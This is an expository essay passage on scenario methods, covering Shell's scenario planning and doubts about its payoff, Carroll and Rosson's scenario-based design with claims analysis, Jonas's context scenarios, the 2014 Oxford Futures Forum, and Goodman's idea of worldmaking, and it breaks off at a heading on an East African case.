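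The large investment most clearly linked to a scenario failed. The early scenarios suggested that higher oil prices would favour coal and nuclear power, and Davidson later said that this work led directly to Shell's investments in both. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomic, which was developing a gas-cooled reactor. In 1981 it sold its share back after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. The business journalist Art Kleiner did more than anyone to make Wack famous, but in *The Man Who Saw the Future* (2003) even he mentions extremely costly failed investments that the scenarios might have helped Shell avoid.

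Fosbrook quotes two former Shell insiders, Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, who call the evidence of a direct connection between the scenarios and strategy "circumstantial, at best". Fosbrook also claims that the scenarios played no specific role in anticipating the oil crises, but the scenario books and government papers show Shell's planners describing such a crisis before it came. The doubt about profits seems justified. Shell insiders organised and paid for the only public collection of the records, and according to the anniversary book itself, the scenarios mostly influenced decisions implicitly, alongside many other inputs. It is also hard for an outsider to check whether planners have changed how managers see their business.

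### Mysticism and ghostwriters

Wack's interest in perception came partly from outside business. In wartime Paris, he attended the weekly gatherings of the mystic George Gurdjieff, who taught that most people go through life as if asleep. In 1961 he spent five weeks fasting and meditating at the ashram of Svami Prajnanpad in Bengal, where he believed he had learned to "see" without speculating or imagining. Fosbrook argues more broadly that companies took scenario planning from the counterculture and contemplative traditions as well as from the military.

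The Stanford Research Institute in California also influenced Shell's planners. Willis Harman, an electrical engineer interested in psychedelic experience, led studies there of how people's values and ideas of human nature might change industrial society. Wack and Newland visited him before they wrote their scenarios of the mid-1970s. In 1979 two of Shell's planners listed the rejection of materialism and suspicion of large-scale technology among the forces that would shape the company's business. Wack was also enthusiastic about "voluntary simplicity", the idea that people might choose to consume less. Jefferson, who worked with him, was highly sceptical of its value for scenarios.

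It is harder to say how much of this went into the scenarios of 1971 to 1973. No spiritual teaching was needed to work out that Saudi Arabia could earn more from its oil than it could use. Wack sought out what he called "remarkable people", but said he meant acute observers and nothing mystical. The first two published accounts of the method by Shell staff, from 1979 and 1980, do not mention him. The date of a famous retreat to a monastery in the south of France is also unclear. Turnbull tells of it before the talk of September 1972, while Fosbrook dates it to May 1974.

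Fosbrook shows that the image of Wack as a visionary took shape later, in print. Napier Collyns, a former member of the scenario team, arranged the publication of the 1985 articles and then suggested Wack as a subject to Harriet Rubin, an editor who was starting a line of business books. She commissioned Kleiner, whose 1989 article presented Wack as a heretic. Kleiner went on to ghostwrite books by two other Shell planners, Peter Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View* (1991) and Arie de Geus's *The Living Company* (1997). He also worked on the manuscript of Peter Senge's bestseller *The Fifth Discipline* (1990), which praises Shell's scenarios. These books agree about Shell partly because Kleiner worked on all of them. Meanwhile, Collyns and Schwartz had helped found the Global Business Network, a consulting firm that sold scenario planning to companies.

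Companies that adopted the method in the 1990s were therefore relying largely on the reputations of a few well-connected people, though this does not make the method a bad one.

### Three schools and a complaint about theory

Ron Bradfield and colleagues divided the field into three schools in a 2005 history of scenario techniques, and later writers have mostly kept the division. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) name the schools in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* as intuitive logics, *la prospective* and probabilistic modified trends. Shell's approach belongs to intuitive logics. After Gaston Berger's death, followers of *la prospective* applied it to public questions such as education and regional planning. Planners in the probabilistic school extend past trends, then adjust them for events that might change their course, for example using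 the cross-impact analysis described in the first section.

The boundaries between the intuitive, French and probabilistic schools were less clear at the time. Shell was trying out probabilistic methods, and its paper of January 1971, in which it did not envisage oil above $2.75, had "A Probabilistic Approach" in its title but also contained a section on writing scenarios. Wack, who founded the intuitive school, had learned from the French one. Davis, in an account of how Shell builds scenarios, lists *la prospective* among the influences that Wack acknowledged.

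Intuitive logics attracted the most criticism from business academics. Henry Mintzberg and Michael Porter were among those who considered scenario planning more an art than a management science. Later critics called its theory "dismal" and said its methods were in "chaos". *The Scenario Planning Paradox* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) traces this complaint to two articles from 2001 and 2002 and finds that authors repeated it for more than a decade, usually to introduce a contribution of their own. Some responded to the lack of theory by importing a new one from another field, while others responded to the excess of methods by proposing a new classification. This left the field with more unconnected theories and competing classifications for later authors to criticize.

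Spaniol and Rowland describe two possible responses to the complaint about the variety of scenario theories and methods. Scholars could regard the variety as richness, or they could accept the complaint and run tests to find out which theories and methods to discard. Spaniol and Rowland do not choose between the two. The first response is more comfortable, but it would leave a company with no way to tell a good method from a bad one.

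In 1993 Paul Schoemaker published experiments with business students on overconfidence and on the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. The fallacy makes scenarios both useful and risky. A story about an oil embargo can make people take seriously a possibility they had dismissed, but each added detail makes the story more convincing and less probable.

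Wright and colleagues reply to the critics that academics have since studied intuitive logics both conceptually and empirically, and have developed many improved versions. They also insist that a method needs a theory researchers can test, and that anecdotes of success in particular circumstances do not show that it works in general. The story of Shell and the oil shock is unusually well documented, but by that standard it is still an anecdote.

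### What the tradition settled on

Wack worked for Shell executives who could order tankers or cancel refineries, and he judged a scenario by whether it changed what they did. The planners who learned from Shell also worked with decision-makers. When former Shell planners ran scenario workshops in South Africa during the last days of apartheid, the participants were political and economic leaders.

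They also inherited a subject, the business environment. At Shell this included reserves, taxes, exchange rates, government strategies and, increasingly, changes in public values.

Documents were the part of Wack's work that other organisations could most easily copy, although he said that producing them was not the purpose of planning. They included the scenario book, which at Shell could run to a hundred pages, and diagrams such as the river. Schwartz's 1991 book added the two-by-two matrix in an appendix. The matrix was easy to teach, and planners adopted it, although Wack had tried the same arrangement in France and found it unsatisfactory. The long meetings and interviews in which he had tried to change managers' minds were much harder to pass on.

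Wack thought of scenarios as something to design. He compared planners to two architects who use the same materials to put up a good building and a bad one. But he was designing an executive's picture of the oil market, in which motorists appeared only as a rate of growth in demand.

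## Scenario-based design: stories about people using things

In the late 1980s, psychologists in the computer industry began to write stories about one person using a computer, while planners were writing about whole markets. The best known of these psychologists, John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson, worked at IBM's research centre in New York State and later moved to Virginia Tech. Their field was human-computer interaction, which studies how people use computers and how to make them easier to use.

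Software developers of the time usually started from a functional specification, a list of the operations a system had to perform. A word processor could meet its specification and a secretary might still be unable to use it on her first morning, because the specification did not describe her or her work. Carroll and Rosson proposed starting with a description of the secretary's morning and using it to work out what the software should do.

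Other researchers were using scenarios too, and they soon disagreed about how to use the word, as planners had. In 1990 Jakob Nielsen sorted scenarios by purpose, such as explaining an interface to colleagues or testing it. Two years later Campbell wanted a different name for each purpose. Anggreeni and van der Voort, who review these schemes in *Tracing the Scenarios in Scenario-Based Product Design*, think neither could last because people kept finding new uses for scenarios and one story often serves several purposes.

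### The first idea and the second

Rosson and Carroll set out their method in *Scenario-Based Design*, a chapter in a 2002 handbook of human-computer interaction. They start by observing that designers tend to propose a solution before they understand the problem. This is partly sensible, since a draft solution is often the quickest way to find out what the problem is. But designers grow attached to the draft and keep it after it has stopped fitting. They also reuse parts of earlier work because they know them well, and look at too few alternatives.

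A scenario is meant to make the first idea easy to abandon. A team will defend a screen it has spent three months programming, but it can write another page of text if the first took only an hour. In *Making Use*, Carroll calls scenarios "at once concrete and flexible", meaning that they are definite enough to criticise and simple to change. He also thinks they help designers reflect on their work as they do it, let people without technical training join in, and keep attention on the user despite pressure from budgets and clients.

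Writers can choose how much of the design a story decides. In an example from Anggreeni and van der Voort, a woman called Alice turns up the television. If she uses the remote control, the designers still have to decide what it looks like. If she turns a knob clockwise, they have already made that decision, perhaps without meaning to. Carroll therefore wants early stories to stay general, though some detail always gets in.

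A scenario of Alice and her remote control already contains a solution, so writing it down could strengthen designers' attachment to it, which Rosson and Carroll want to weaken. Schoemaker's work on the conjunction fallacy supports this concern, since a detailed story can convince people more than it should. Rosson and Carroll guard against this with claims analysis, in which the writers of a story must look for what is wrong with it.

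### How the method works

The team first visits the people who will use the system, watches what they do and asks who else has a stake in the result. It then writes *problem scenarios*, stories of current practice. These have an invented character and a typical day but no new technology, so they are not design scenarios in the sense of the first section. They record both what goes well now and what goes badly, because a new system can easily destroy something people valued but nobody had written down.

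The team then writes design scenarios at three levels. An *activity scenario* describes what the person will be able to do, an *information scenario* adds what the system shows them, and an *interaction scenario* adds what they do to operate it. Rosson and Carroll's example is a student who joins a science fiction club online.

At present the club meets on Thursday evenings and has a web page that nobody keeps up to date. The student has a class on Thursdays, so she learns about the discussions a week late, if at all.

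In the activity version, she has a free hour on Wednesday morning and visits the club online. Two members are arguing about the ending of a novel, and she joins in. The story does not mention a screen, so the team can ask whether members would want to talk outside the meetings, and whether the meetings would suffer if they did.

The information version describes what she sees when she arrives. The names of the two members who are present appear beside their last few remarks, and a line sets off what is new since her last visit. The team has to consider whether she will understand that these two people are there now or mistake the names for a list of the club's officers.

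In the interaction version she picks the club from a list, clicks in a box, types her remark and presses a key to send it. While she types, the others can see that a reply is coming. Here the team can ask what happens if she presses the key too early.

Separating the levels lets the team reject an idea before working on its details. For example, if the members turn out to want nothing between Thursdays, the team doesn't need to discuss the box.

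### Claims analysis

At each stage the team picks out the features that matter most in the story and lists the good and bad consequences that each could have for the user. Rosson and Carroll call such a list a claim. For the club, again with invented details, three claims might read like this:

| Feature | Possible benefits | Possible harms |
|---|---|---|
| The page shows which members are online | A newcomer sees that the club is alive and can join a conversation | An empty list makes the club look dead, and some members may not want others to know when they are there |
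| Old discussions stay on the page | A member who missed a week can catch up | A newcomer may feel that everything has already been argued, and a careless remark stays visible for years |
| The club appears as a building on a map of the town | People who know the town find the club without instructions | The map slows down everyone who already knows where to go |

The team then changes the design to keep the benefits and reduce the harms. It might let members hide their names, or show the date of the next meeting when nobody is online. Each change brings new consequences, so the team repeats the process. In answering particular complaints, the team comes up with the alternatives that designers are said to neglect.

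Designers also use claims to decide what to test. If the team believes that a list of names will draw newcomers into conversation, it can build a prototype, ask some newcomers to use it and watch whether they speak to anyone. Rosson and Carroll turn claims into measurable targets, such as that a newcomer should post a first remark within five minutes. They test repeatedly during development to improve the design, and again at the end to check it against the targets. Wack could not test his scenarios this way, because planners cannot reproduce an oil crisis in a trial.

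Claims can also be useful after the project ends. Carroll hopes that designers will sort and generalise what they learn, so that the next team to show a list of who is online will know that an empty list puts people off. He sees this as a way round the problem that technical knowledge often arrives after designers need it.

The weakness of claims analysis is that the team writes the claims itself. A team that overlooks a harm in the story will probably overlook it in the claims, and the procedure has no rule for when the team has listed enough harms. A worked example also cannot show whether claims analysis overcomes a team's attachment to its first ideas, because nobody knows what the same team would have designed without it.

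### From software to products

Commercial developers complained about the lack of instructions. Anggreeni and van der Voort cite Dan Diaper, who in 2002 called Carroll's guidance too vague for realistic commercial settings. Carroll had intended the method to be exploratory, as an alternative to methods that break a problem down from the top. Anggreeni and van der Voort sympathise with the companies, which have little time and money for a method that may not work. They observe that Carroll lists the parts of a scenario but leaves the writing to the designer's intuition. Carroll adapted the list from Vladimir Propp's study of the structure of Russian folk tales.

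The two of them work on consumer products at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, where scenarios arrived later than in software. They give three reasons why the methods do not transfer directly. A program usually has a known group of users, while all sorts of people buy a kettle. People mostly used software at a desk, at work or at home, but they take products everywhere. And products involve the body, so a written story may be a poor substitute for handling a mock-up. (Smartphones have since weakened the second reason.)

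They also question the rule that the end user should be the main character. A car has to suit its driver and passengers, but also the mechanic who repairs it, the police officer who stops it and the pedestrian who crosses in front of it, each of whom would tell a different story about it. For Anggreeni and van der Voort, a scenario can even deal with side effects that nobody in it intended. These scenarios include more people, but all of them still live in the same world.

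### What dropped out

Rosson and Carroll's method varies the feature, the task and the level of detail, but keeps the context fixed. Unlike in scenario planning, the team doesn't write several alternative contexts or ask which forces outside its control could change the existing one.

The claims still depend on that context. A list of who is online appeals to people who expect their clubs to be friendly and alarms people who expect to be watched. The same is true of the hospital's scale in the first section. Its designers might note that an automatic reading brings help sooner and that some patients will feel spied on, but the first effect matters more in *Front Room* and the second in *Doorstep*.

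For a lot of software this omission was reasonable. A team that expects to release a program next year and revise it the year after can study its future users, whose circumstances will probably not change much before then. If they do, the team can change the program. A hospital that signs a fifteen-year lease cannot revise its decision that way, and neither could Shell when it ordered a refinery. The number of contexts a designer needs to consider seems to depend mostly on how long the design has to last and how much it costs to change.

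The later writers, at least, knew about scenario planning, so ignorance does not explain the omission. Anggreeni and van der Voort begin their history of scenarios with military planning and Wack's work at Shell, and consider whether scenario planning would suit product designers. They conclude that it would not be enough on its own, because it analyses trends and the forces behind them but ends before anyone makes and evaluates a solution. They add that planning scenarios leave out how a solution can itself change the future it was designed for.

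This is only partly fair to the planners, who do test strategies in each world. But they need a strategy before they can test it, and the planning manuals contain little advice on how to invent a better one. Carroll's method is strong at inventing improvements, so the two approaches might have complemented each other. Anggreeni and van der Voort instead turned to human-computer interaction and software engineering for their methods.

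### Scenarios to steer many designers

A separate group of designers concerned with sustainability did write about whole ways of living. Ezio Manzini, a design theorist in Milan, and the designer François Jégou developed what they called design-orienting scenarios, and their book *Sustainable Everyday* (2003) describes city life that uses fewer resources. These scenarios are meant to give many designers, companies and public bodies a common direction, so that their separate projects have a combined effect.

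Suppose a scenario shows a block of flats whose residents share a laundry, a tool store and a large kitchen. An architect could design the rooms, a manufacturer could build washing machines that last for decades, and a software company could write the booking system. None of them could make the block work alone, and each has more reason to start if the others have seen the same scenario.

In the teaching module *Design Oriented Scenarios*, Manzini, Jégou and Meroni turn this into a procedure for developing product-service systems, which combine goods and services to meet a need, as a shared laundry does. They want to help a large group of people reach "shared – converging – visions" and a range of possible solutions, from which a partnership can choose what to develop for the market.

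Planners use a set of scenarios to keep people from converging too soon, and they would count a panorama of solutions as strategy. Design-orienting scenarios are closer to Gaston Berger's *prospective* because they start from a desired future. With both, a group that has worked hard to agree on a vision has little reason to imagine futures in which it fails. For example, residents may not trust their neighbours with the kitchen, or the city may not permit it.

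The module contains a trace of planning. Manzini and colleagues want communication that supports "strategic conversation", a phrase from the subtitle of a 1996 book on scenarios by Kees van der Heijden, who had led scenario work at Shell. They may have taken it from him, although by then the phrase was also common in management.

### Wolfgang Jonas puts the contexts back

The German design theorist Wolfgang Jonas knew the planning literature well and tried to build it into design. *A Scenario for Design* (Jonas 2001) cites Kahn, both of Wack's 1985 articles, Schwartz, van der Heijden and Michel Godet, the best-known later exponent of *la prospective*. It also cites work on user scenarios.

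His complaint is that others hand designers a finished problem, "thrown over the wall", and ask only for a solution. He wants two steps before that. In analysis, designers work out what the problem is. In projection, they ask what future surroundings the solution will have to survive in. Only then comes synthesis, the making of the solution. Each step has its own scenarios:

- *Analytic scenarios* model the present problem as a system of variables that affect one another.
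- *Context scenarios* describe possible future surroundings, and are planning scenarios in all but name.
- *User scenarios* describe people using the solution, as in human-computer interaction.

For the context scenarios, Jonas follows Schwartz's two-by-two matrix, which he calls *quattro stagioni*, after the pizza. In his example, one axis runs from individualism to new communities and the other from stagnation to innovation. He gives the four worlds striking pictures and names, among them "We're all in the same boat" and "The Raft of the Medusa", after the painting of starving shipwreck survivors. Planners who want names that hide the group's preferences would object to the second name, but Jonas wants names and images that people will remember and use when they design.

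Jonas then puts designs through the same kind of stress test as the hospital's plan, using a table with the options in the rows and the four worlds in the columns. Reading down a column also shows which abilities an organisation would need to do well in that world. But he omits the stories of the four worlds and does not report how any design performed, so the paper shows that the methods can be combined but gives no evidence that combining them leads to better designs.

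Jonas claims that scenario-building is the central activity of design. The claim depends on his broad use of "scenario", which covers a model of variables, a picture of society, a story about a cash machine and even his own theory of design. In this sense, most of what designers do would count as scenario-building. The narrower claim, that designers should imagine several future surroundings before they settle on a solution, is easier to dispute and more useful.

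He also has a professional interest in it. He thinks designers have become assistants to marketing, and that those who help define problems would deal with economists and engineers as equals.

Jonas's account of projection combines two questions that planners try to keep separate. Wack's question is how the surroundings might look in the future. Berger's is "How do we want to live?", which Jonas includes in his diagram of the process. A group that mixes the two can end up with one future world it likes and three it does not, and design only for the one it likes.

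Unlike Carroll, Jonas argues that designers cannot get inside another person's mind and should not try. In his view, someone designing a cash machine needs to understand only how customers communicate with machines in that situation, not the whole person. At the time, many designers were doing the opposite, giving their characters names, histories and feelings.

Jonas also tried his approach with a company. *Design scenario building*, by Hohmann and Jonas, describes a three-month project between a design school and Hitachi's European design centre about how people might communicate in ten to fifteen years. They say they took scenario thinking from policy-making and strategic planning, and they wanted to see whether it could connect large changes in society with the details of a device. They concluded that it was useful but needed modification, though they were assessing their own project.

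### One elephant or several

By the early 2000s, designers used "scenario" to mean many things. Go and Carroll (2004), in *The blind men and the elephant*, compare the various views of scenario-based system design to the story of six blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant and describe it differently.

The metaphor assumes that there is one elephant. This is reasonable within software, where an engineer who writes a scenario to find out what a system must do and a designer who writes one to improve the screen both describe somebody using the system. The metaphor works less well when it includes planners, because Doreen's morning does not belong to any one of the hospital's four worlds.

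In 1998 Carroll had already published a framework with Jarke and Bui that, according to Anggreeni and van der Voort, drew on strategic management as well as human-computer interaction and software engineering. The two practices were therefore separated more by method than by lack of knowledge. Carroll, Jonas, and Anggreeni and van der Voort had all read about planning, and Jonas adopted its matrix almost unchanged. In these cases designers read the planners' work, but none shows a planner learning to write scenarios from Rosson and Carroll.

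## The Oxford Futures Forum of 2014: planners and designers compare methods

The fourth Oxford Futures Forum, in May 2014, brought together about 70 people from universities, consultancies, design, government, business and the arts for two days to compare scenario planning with design. The forum was held every three years from 2005 and paired scenario planning with a different field each time, earlier ones being social ecology (the study of organisations together with their surroundings), sensemaking and complexity. Before the 2014 meeting, designers such as Wolfgang Jonas had learned about planning mostly from books.

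Cynthia Selin, Lucy Kimbell, Rafael Ramírez and Yasser Bhatti convened the meeting and wrote the main account of it. They believe it was the first to bring together the leading people from both fields.

### How the meeting worked

The conveners invited 980 people, found through their own contacts, earlier Forums, recommendations from scholars and the alumni of two Oxford executive courses. They received 83 abstracts, about one for every twelve invitations, so the participants were people already interested enough in the subject to travel for it. Each abstract had to offer an idea to explore, but its author did not need a finished paper. McAllum (2014), in *Inflection point*, argued that a design revolution that matters would first need persuasive scenarios of a sustainable, networked society. Another abstract, *Scenarios & Design* (2014), called designed things "refugees from future contexts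 in the present".

The forum held three rounds of group discussion instead of the usual speeches. The conveners took eight topics for the first round from the abstracts. In the second, participants wrote topics on a board and found others who wanted to discuss them, forming eleven groups. The last round had five topics and a studio stocked with paper, foam board and craft supplies, where each group had to make something that represented its discussion. Groups reported back through plays and games as well as talks.

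The forum also included *Future Things*, an exhibition of ten objects that every first-round group toured with one of the exhibitors. MindLab, an innovation unit inside the Danish government, showed a game of card, foam board and wood that helped teachers explore a new education policy. Ilona Gaynor's installation *Paper Moon* included figurines, printed documents, a modified laser printer, and a piece of cake with a knife. The conveners knew that exhibiting most such objects separates them from the work they belong to.

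### Nine points of contact

Afterwards Selin and colleagues sorted what they had heard into nine points of contact between the fields. Five came from themes they had proposed, and the other four from the discussions.

| Point of contact | Planners | Designers |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative discovery | Research, review and rewrite their stories in rounds | Try out solutions in order to understand the problem |
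| Materials and the body | Work mostly with words, slides and wall charts | Make mock-ups and prototypes |
| Human experience | Attend to who takes part in a workshop and who has power there | Study how people live and use things |
| Purpose | Build scenarios for a particular user and use | Try to improve an existing situation |
| Translating differences | Use a scenario set to compare conflicting views | Use drawings and models to help specialists work together |
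| Seeing afresh | Look back at the present from an imagined future | Reframe the problem |
| Systems thinking | Have used it since the RAND years | Came to it late and uneasily |
| Multiple interpretations | Offer several worlds side by side | Make objects that people can read in several ways |
| Narrative | Tell stories about the wider world | Tell stories about a person using something |

Several of these similarities, such as working in rounds and having a purpose, apply to most skilled work. The group that compared the stages of the two processes did not agree that they matched. Materials and systems thinking are more informative points of comparison because in each case one field has long experience that the other lacks.

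### Objects from the future

Participants found that scenarios made a stronger impression as newspaper articles, street signs or packaging. Selin and colleagues give the example of a cereal box from 2040 whose label states that growing the ingredients removes more carbon dioxide from the air than it adds. Someone looking at the box could infer that cereal is still sold in boxes, that somebody measures the carbon, and that the company expects its customers to care about it.

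The box does not explain how the world got that way, which Herman Kahn thought a scenario had to do. A planner would also want a box from each of the other worlds, perhaps including one that advertises a high calorie count. The evidence that objects work better is the impression of people who had just been making them. Paul Schoemaker's work on detailed stories is a reason to be cautious about convincing boxes as well.

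One group staged a fashion show with politicians as the models and mocked up a magazine cover with the headline "Tailoring Voting" to argue that voters already choose politicians much as they choose clothes. The work comments on the present and gives a planner nothing to test a strategy against.

Another group acted out an imagined 2025 meeting of the Forum, whose members could no longer organise anything because of constant upheaval. Flickering lights and sudden noises kept interrupting the performance, so the audience felt some of the disorder. This was a small example of the staged futures covered in a later section.

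### Systems and stories

Professional design developed partly around industrial manufacturing, where other people decided on the business model. Selin and colleagues think this is why many designers look closely at a person's encounter with an object and ignore the system around it. In the 1980s, user-centred design added the user and the task to designers' concerns. Designers have since taken on services, behaviour and public policy, and it has become less clear what they are expert in. Gastroenterologists had already used scenarios to consider their profession's future, but the forum's conveners knew of no extensive attempt by designers to do the same.

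Planners use systems to make their stories plausible. In a system diagram, they link factors that affect one another, without saying when. When they trace these links over time, the factors become events and the diagram becomes a story. In the hospital's *Kitchen Table* world, for example, a shortage of nurses means that relatives must provide more care. Some of those relatives are nurses who give up their jobs to do it, which makes the shortage worse. The diagram shows this as a loop with no beginning, but the story might begin in 2034 with a ward sister who resigns to look after her father.

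The group that discussed systems agreed that past data were becoming less useful for prediction. It concluded that planners and designers could involve more people by relying more on experience and on trying things out than on data. The oil case suggests that data still matter, since Pierre Wack's argument at Shell depended on them.

### The Crit Kit

One group was concerned that stories about the future hide political choices, so it made the Crit Kit, a set of questions and tags for finding what a scenario or piece of design fiction omits. The group thought that such stories often leave out religious and political values, changes in gender roles, the materials a product uses up, crime, corruption, waste and the failure of technology. The kit also reflects broader questions from critical writing on the future, such as who decides what counts as a utopia and who is missing from the conversation.

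The hospital's scenarios would not do well. The staff never said which relatives do the caring in *Kitchen Table*. If daughters do more of it than sons, the card on the fridge, which looked like the cheap solution, works partly because women provide unpaid labour. Nobody asked what happens in Doreen's story when the scale's battery runs out, or who else might want to buy her readings.

The Crit Kit would be useful in both design and planning. A design team that uses claims analysis to find a feature's effects on its user could use the kit to find what the story assumes about everyone else. A planning team could use it before the stress test, while the team can still correct a scenario that assumes too much. The group observed that a certain class of people often shapes the future. People of that class could use the kit to notice who is missing, but they would have to invite those people to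 learn what they think. Selin and colleagues describe no use of the kit after the Forum.

### Five forms of contact

The conveners had expected to find overlap between planning and design. They came away with a list of five kinds of contact:

- **Overlap**: some participants placed themselves in both fields at once.
- **Feeding in**: people who stayed within one field supplied ideas to the other.
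- **Bridging**: people translated the concerns of one field into terms the other could use.
- **Tension**: participants disagreed in ways that might turn out to be productive.
- **Repulsion**: contact drove the two fields further apart.

The organisers of such a meeting had every reason to report overlap, so reporting repulsion too makes their account more believable. However, they do not say how common each was. Their example of repulsion is a group called the Ministry of Design Futures, but unfortunately they do not explain what its members objected to. Anyone hoping to combine the two practices could learn a lot from those objections.

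The highlights of the article by Selin and colleagues suggest that some of the tension arose because planners and designers value ambiguity, provocation and materials differently. A planner uses a two-by-two matrix to reduce a confusing situation to four worlds that a board can discuss, whereas Gaynor seems to have combined the cake and laser printer to prevent any single interpretation.

Selin and colleagues also observed that many designers have to make something before they can describe it, whereas planners need the description first. In the hospital's case, a designer would put a cardboard scale in a flat and see where it got in the way. A planner would first ask who will be nursing in 2040. If a team that wants to do both starts with the scale, it will probably assume today's world without noticing. If it starts with the scenarios, it may spend months without a prototype for Doreen to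 try.

The observation is plausible, but the conveners seem to have believed it before they watched the participants at the Forum, since they had asked the planners to make things before describing them and the designers to explain their work in words. It also fits some designers less well than others. John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson's teams, for example, write several rounds of stories before they build a prototype.

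The conveners also acknowledge that most participants were Western and that, with only a dozen scholarships to offer, they lost some people who had no institution to pay for them. They tried to balance planners and designers but did not label anyone as either. This probably helped people to switch roles, but it makes claims about what "planners" and "designers" did at the Forum harder to check. Ramírez also directs the Oxford Scenarios Programme, which teaches the method to executives, so he was not a neutral judge of how well scenario planning works with other fields.

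### What came of it

Selin and colleagues count 21 initiatives for joint research and practice that began at the 2014 Forum, but do not list them. Nobody seems to have published a record of how many survived. The meeting also led to a special issue of the journal *Futures*, published in November 2015. Earlier Forums had led to two books (2005), two papers and a set of scenarios (2008), and, by the time of writing, a single paper (2011).

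*Introduction to the special issue in futures on design and scenarios* (Bhatti, Selin and colleagues, 2015) opens the issue, and the conveners' account of the Forum follows. Three of the four conveners were also among the four people who wrote the introduction. In *Scenarios and the art of worldmaking*, a more theoretical article, Vervoort, Bendor and colleagues (2015) propose that scenario builders should treat the present as well as the future as something people construct. The next section discusses this idea.

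*The New Narrative* (2015), by Paul Graham Raven and Shirin Elahi, is the article most clearly influenced by the Forum, whose organisers and participants they thank for their help. Raven and Elahi put scenarios and designs into one large category, "narratives of futurity", meaning any subjective account of possibilities that nobody has yet realised. The category also includes political manifestos, advertisements, budgets and New Year's resolutions. They think that these things differ in purpose but that their techniques are much the same. The category is weak evidence of a kinship between planners and designers, as is Herbert Simon's definition of design.

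Raven and Elahi's practical advice is better. They distinguish the data and trends that make up an imagined world from the questions that trace a path through it, and both from the final form in which an audience meets it. They then ask how each choice of form affects the audience. Shell's 2008 scenarios, for instance, use the present tense and have governments and companies as characters, which makes the text seem impartial although Shell is still telling the story. A film of an imagined device can easily look like an advertisement for it, because film lends itself to spectacle, while prose is better at showing how people treat one another. A team that wanted a debate about Doreen's scale might therefore do better with two pages of text than with a beautiful video.

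Raven and Elahi predicted these effects from literary and film theory and did not test the different forms on audiences. They say their framework still needs to be tested through a wide survey of science fiction and of planners' and designers' work. They also warn that design fiction can shade into deception, and they want planners and designers to discuss the ethics of this.

The Forum's influence on planning is harder to find. The University of Oxford says in *Building Organisational Resilience Using the Oxford Scenario Planning Approach to Reframe Strategy*, a case study for Britain's 2021 research assessment, that work with Forum participants, including work on design, informed the school's current method. Executives who learn this method alternate between "upframing", or viewing their situation from a wider future context, and "downframing", or immersing themselves in what a particular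 world would mean in practice. Downframing resembles what a designer does by sending Doreen through *Kitchen Table*. But the university names social ecology as the method's core theoretical root, and none of the six publications it cites is about design, although one deals with the aesthetics of storytelling.

Similarly, in the university's main business example, 25 executives from Rolls-Royce built a set of scenarios in a three-day workshop in 2016, and the company now uses them at least once a year to stress-test its plans. All of this would have been familiar to Shell's planners, and the university mentions no designers or prototypes in the example.

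The next Forum, in June 2017, was about climate change, but some contributors still approached it through design. Morrison (2017), in *Shaping shared futures as climates for change*, described a community space in the Norwegian town of Vardø that drew on participatory design, in which future users help with the design. *What Have We Got to Lose?* (2017) contrasted climate strategies, which need some degree of control, with writing on innovation that values a lack of control.

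Planners and designers also kept working together elsewhere. Candy and Potter's *Design and Futures* collects 30 pieces by 49 contributors from 16 countries. It builds on more than a decade of earlier work in which people designed objects and experiences from imagined futures, so much of this exchange would probably have happened without the Oxford meeting.

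## Scenarios as worldmaking

The hospital staff in the first section imagined four versions of 2040, but they started from one list of forces and so from one version of the present. Vervoort and colleagues, in the special issue that followed the Oxford Forum, want planners to question that starting point too. They argue that people construct the present much as they construct scenarios, and that participants in a workshop may have constructed different versions of it. They call this construction worldmaking, a term they took from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman.

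### Goodman's five operations

"The sun always moves" and "the sun never moves" are both true, each within its own frame of reference, and nobody can say how the sun behaves apart from every frame. Goodman (1978), in *Ways of Worldmaking*, thinks the same holds far beyond astronomy. Physicists, biologists and painters all give accounts of the world, and there are no rules for turning physics into Van Gogh's vision, or Van Gogh's into Canaletto's. Nor can anyone check these versions against the world as it is before people describe it, because saying what that world is like produces another version. Goodman therefore treats the right versions as worlds in themselves.

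Goodman describes five ways people make new worlds out of old ones. The ways overlap, and he doesn't claim that the list is complete.

- *Composition and decomposition* join things into wholes or split them up. A baseball game can use a dozen balls, but the spectators follow a single "ball in play".
- *Weighting* changes the emphasis. Two painters can portray the same man and bring out different features.
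- *Ordering* changes the arrangement. Wavelengths of light run in a line from short to long, but a colour wheel bends the hues into a circle, so that violet sits next to red.
- *Deletion and supplementation* remove some material and fill in the rest. Giacometti drew a walking man as a head, hands and feet on blank paper, and viewers supply the body.
- *Deformation* reshapes things. A physicist draws a smooth curve that misses some of the measurements, and a caricaturist stretches a nose.

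Goodman also says that all his worlds are actual, unlike the possible worlds other philosophers were studying, which are imagined alternatives to a single actual one. A planning scenario looks much more like a possible world, so his argument applies most directly to the description of the present, which planners usually hurry through.

### From many views to many worlds

Vervoort and colleagues combine Goodman's idea with "discordant pluralism", a way of keeping opposed positions in contact without merging them. Gregory (1992) developed discordant pluralism in *Critical Systems Thinking and Pluralism*, in response to systems theorists who matched each method to the type of problem it suited. She objected that methods separated this way can't criticise one another, and that a scheme for reconciling them tends to absorb what is most foreign in each.

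Gregory's example is the argument over abortion. People who have to choose one side stop asking questions, while those who accept that both sides have a legitimate case still disagree but can ask up to what stage of a pregnancy, and in what circumstances, the law should allow it. She expects any agreement they reach to be local and temporary, and wants a wider community to be able to criticise it. She excludes some positions, such as fascism and apartheid.

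Vervoort and colleagues extend pluralism to ontology, the question of what exists. In an ordinary workshop, a facilitator treats disagreement about the present as several views of one world, and either combines them or finds out who is mistaken. But suppose a herder and a trade official discuss a pasture that lies across a border. The herder sees one pasture, and the official sees two pieces of land in two countries. Neither is wrong about the grass, and a better survey would not settle their disagreement. Vervoort and colleagues want participants to have "ontological agency", which here would mean that the herder has a say in what the map shows as well as in what happens to the land.

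A planner can probably adopt the practice without the philosophy. Goodman himself thought the dispute over whether there is one world with many aspects or many worlds was nearly empty, since people can take the one as many or the many as one. In the workshop, the important thing is that nobody's account of the present automatically becomes the standard for the others. The danger is that people will use "different worlds" to defend plain errors. A rain gauge can show whether the rains failed in a given year, and Goodman, who accepted the sciences "at full value", does not justify ignoring the reading.

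### Rebuilding the present: an East African case

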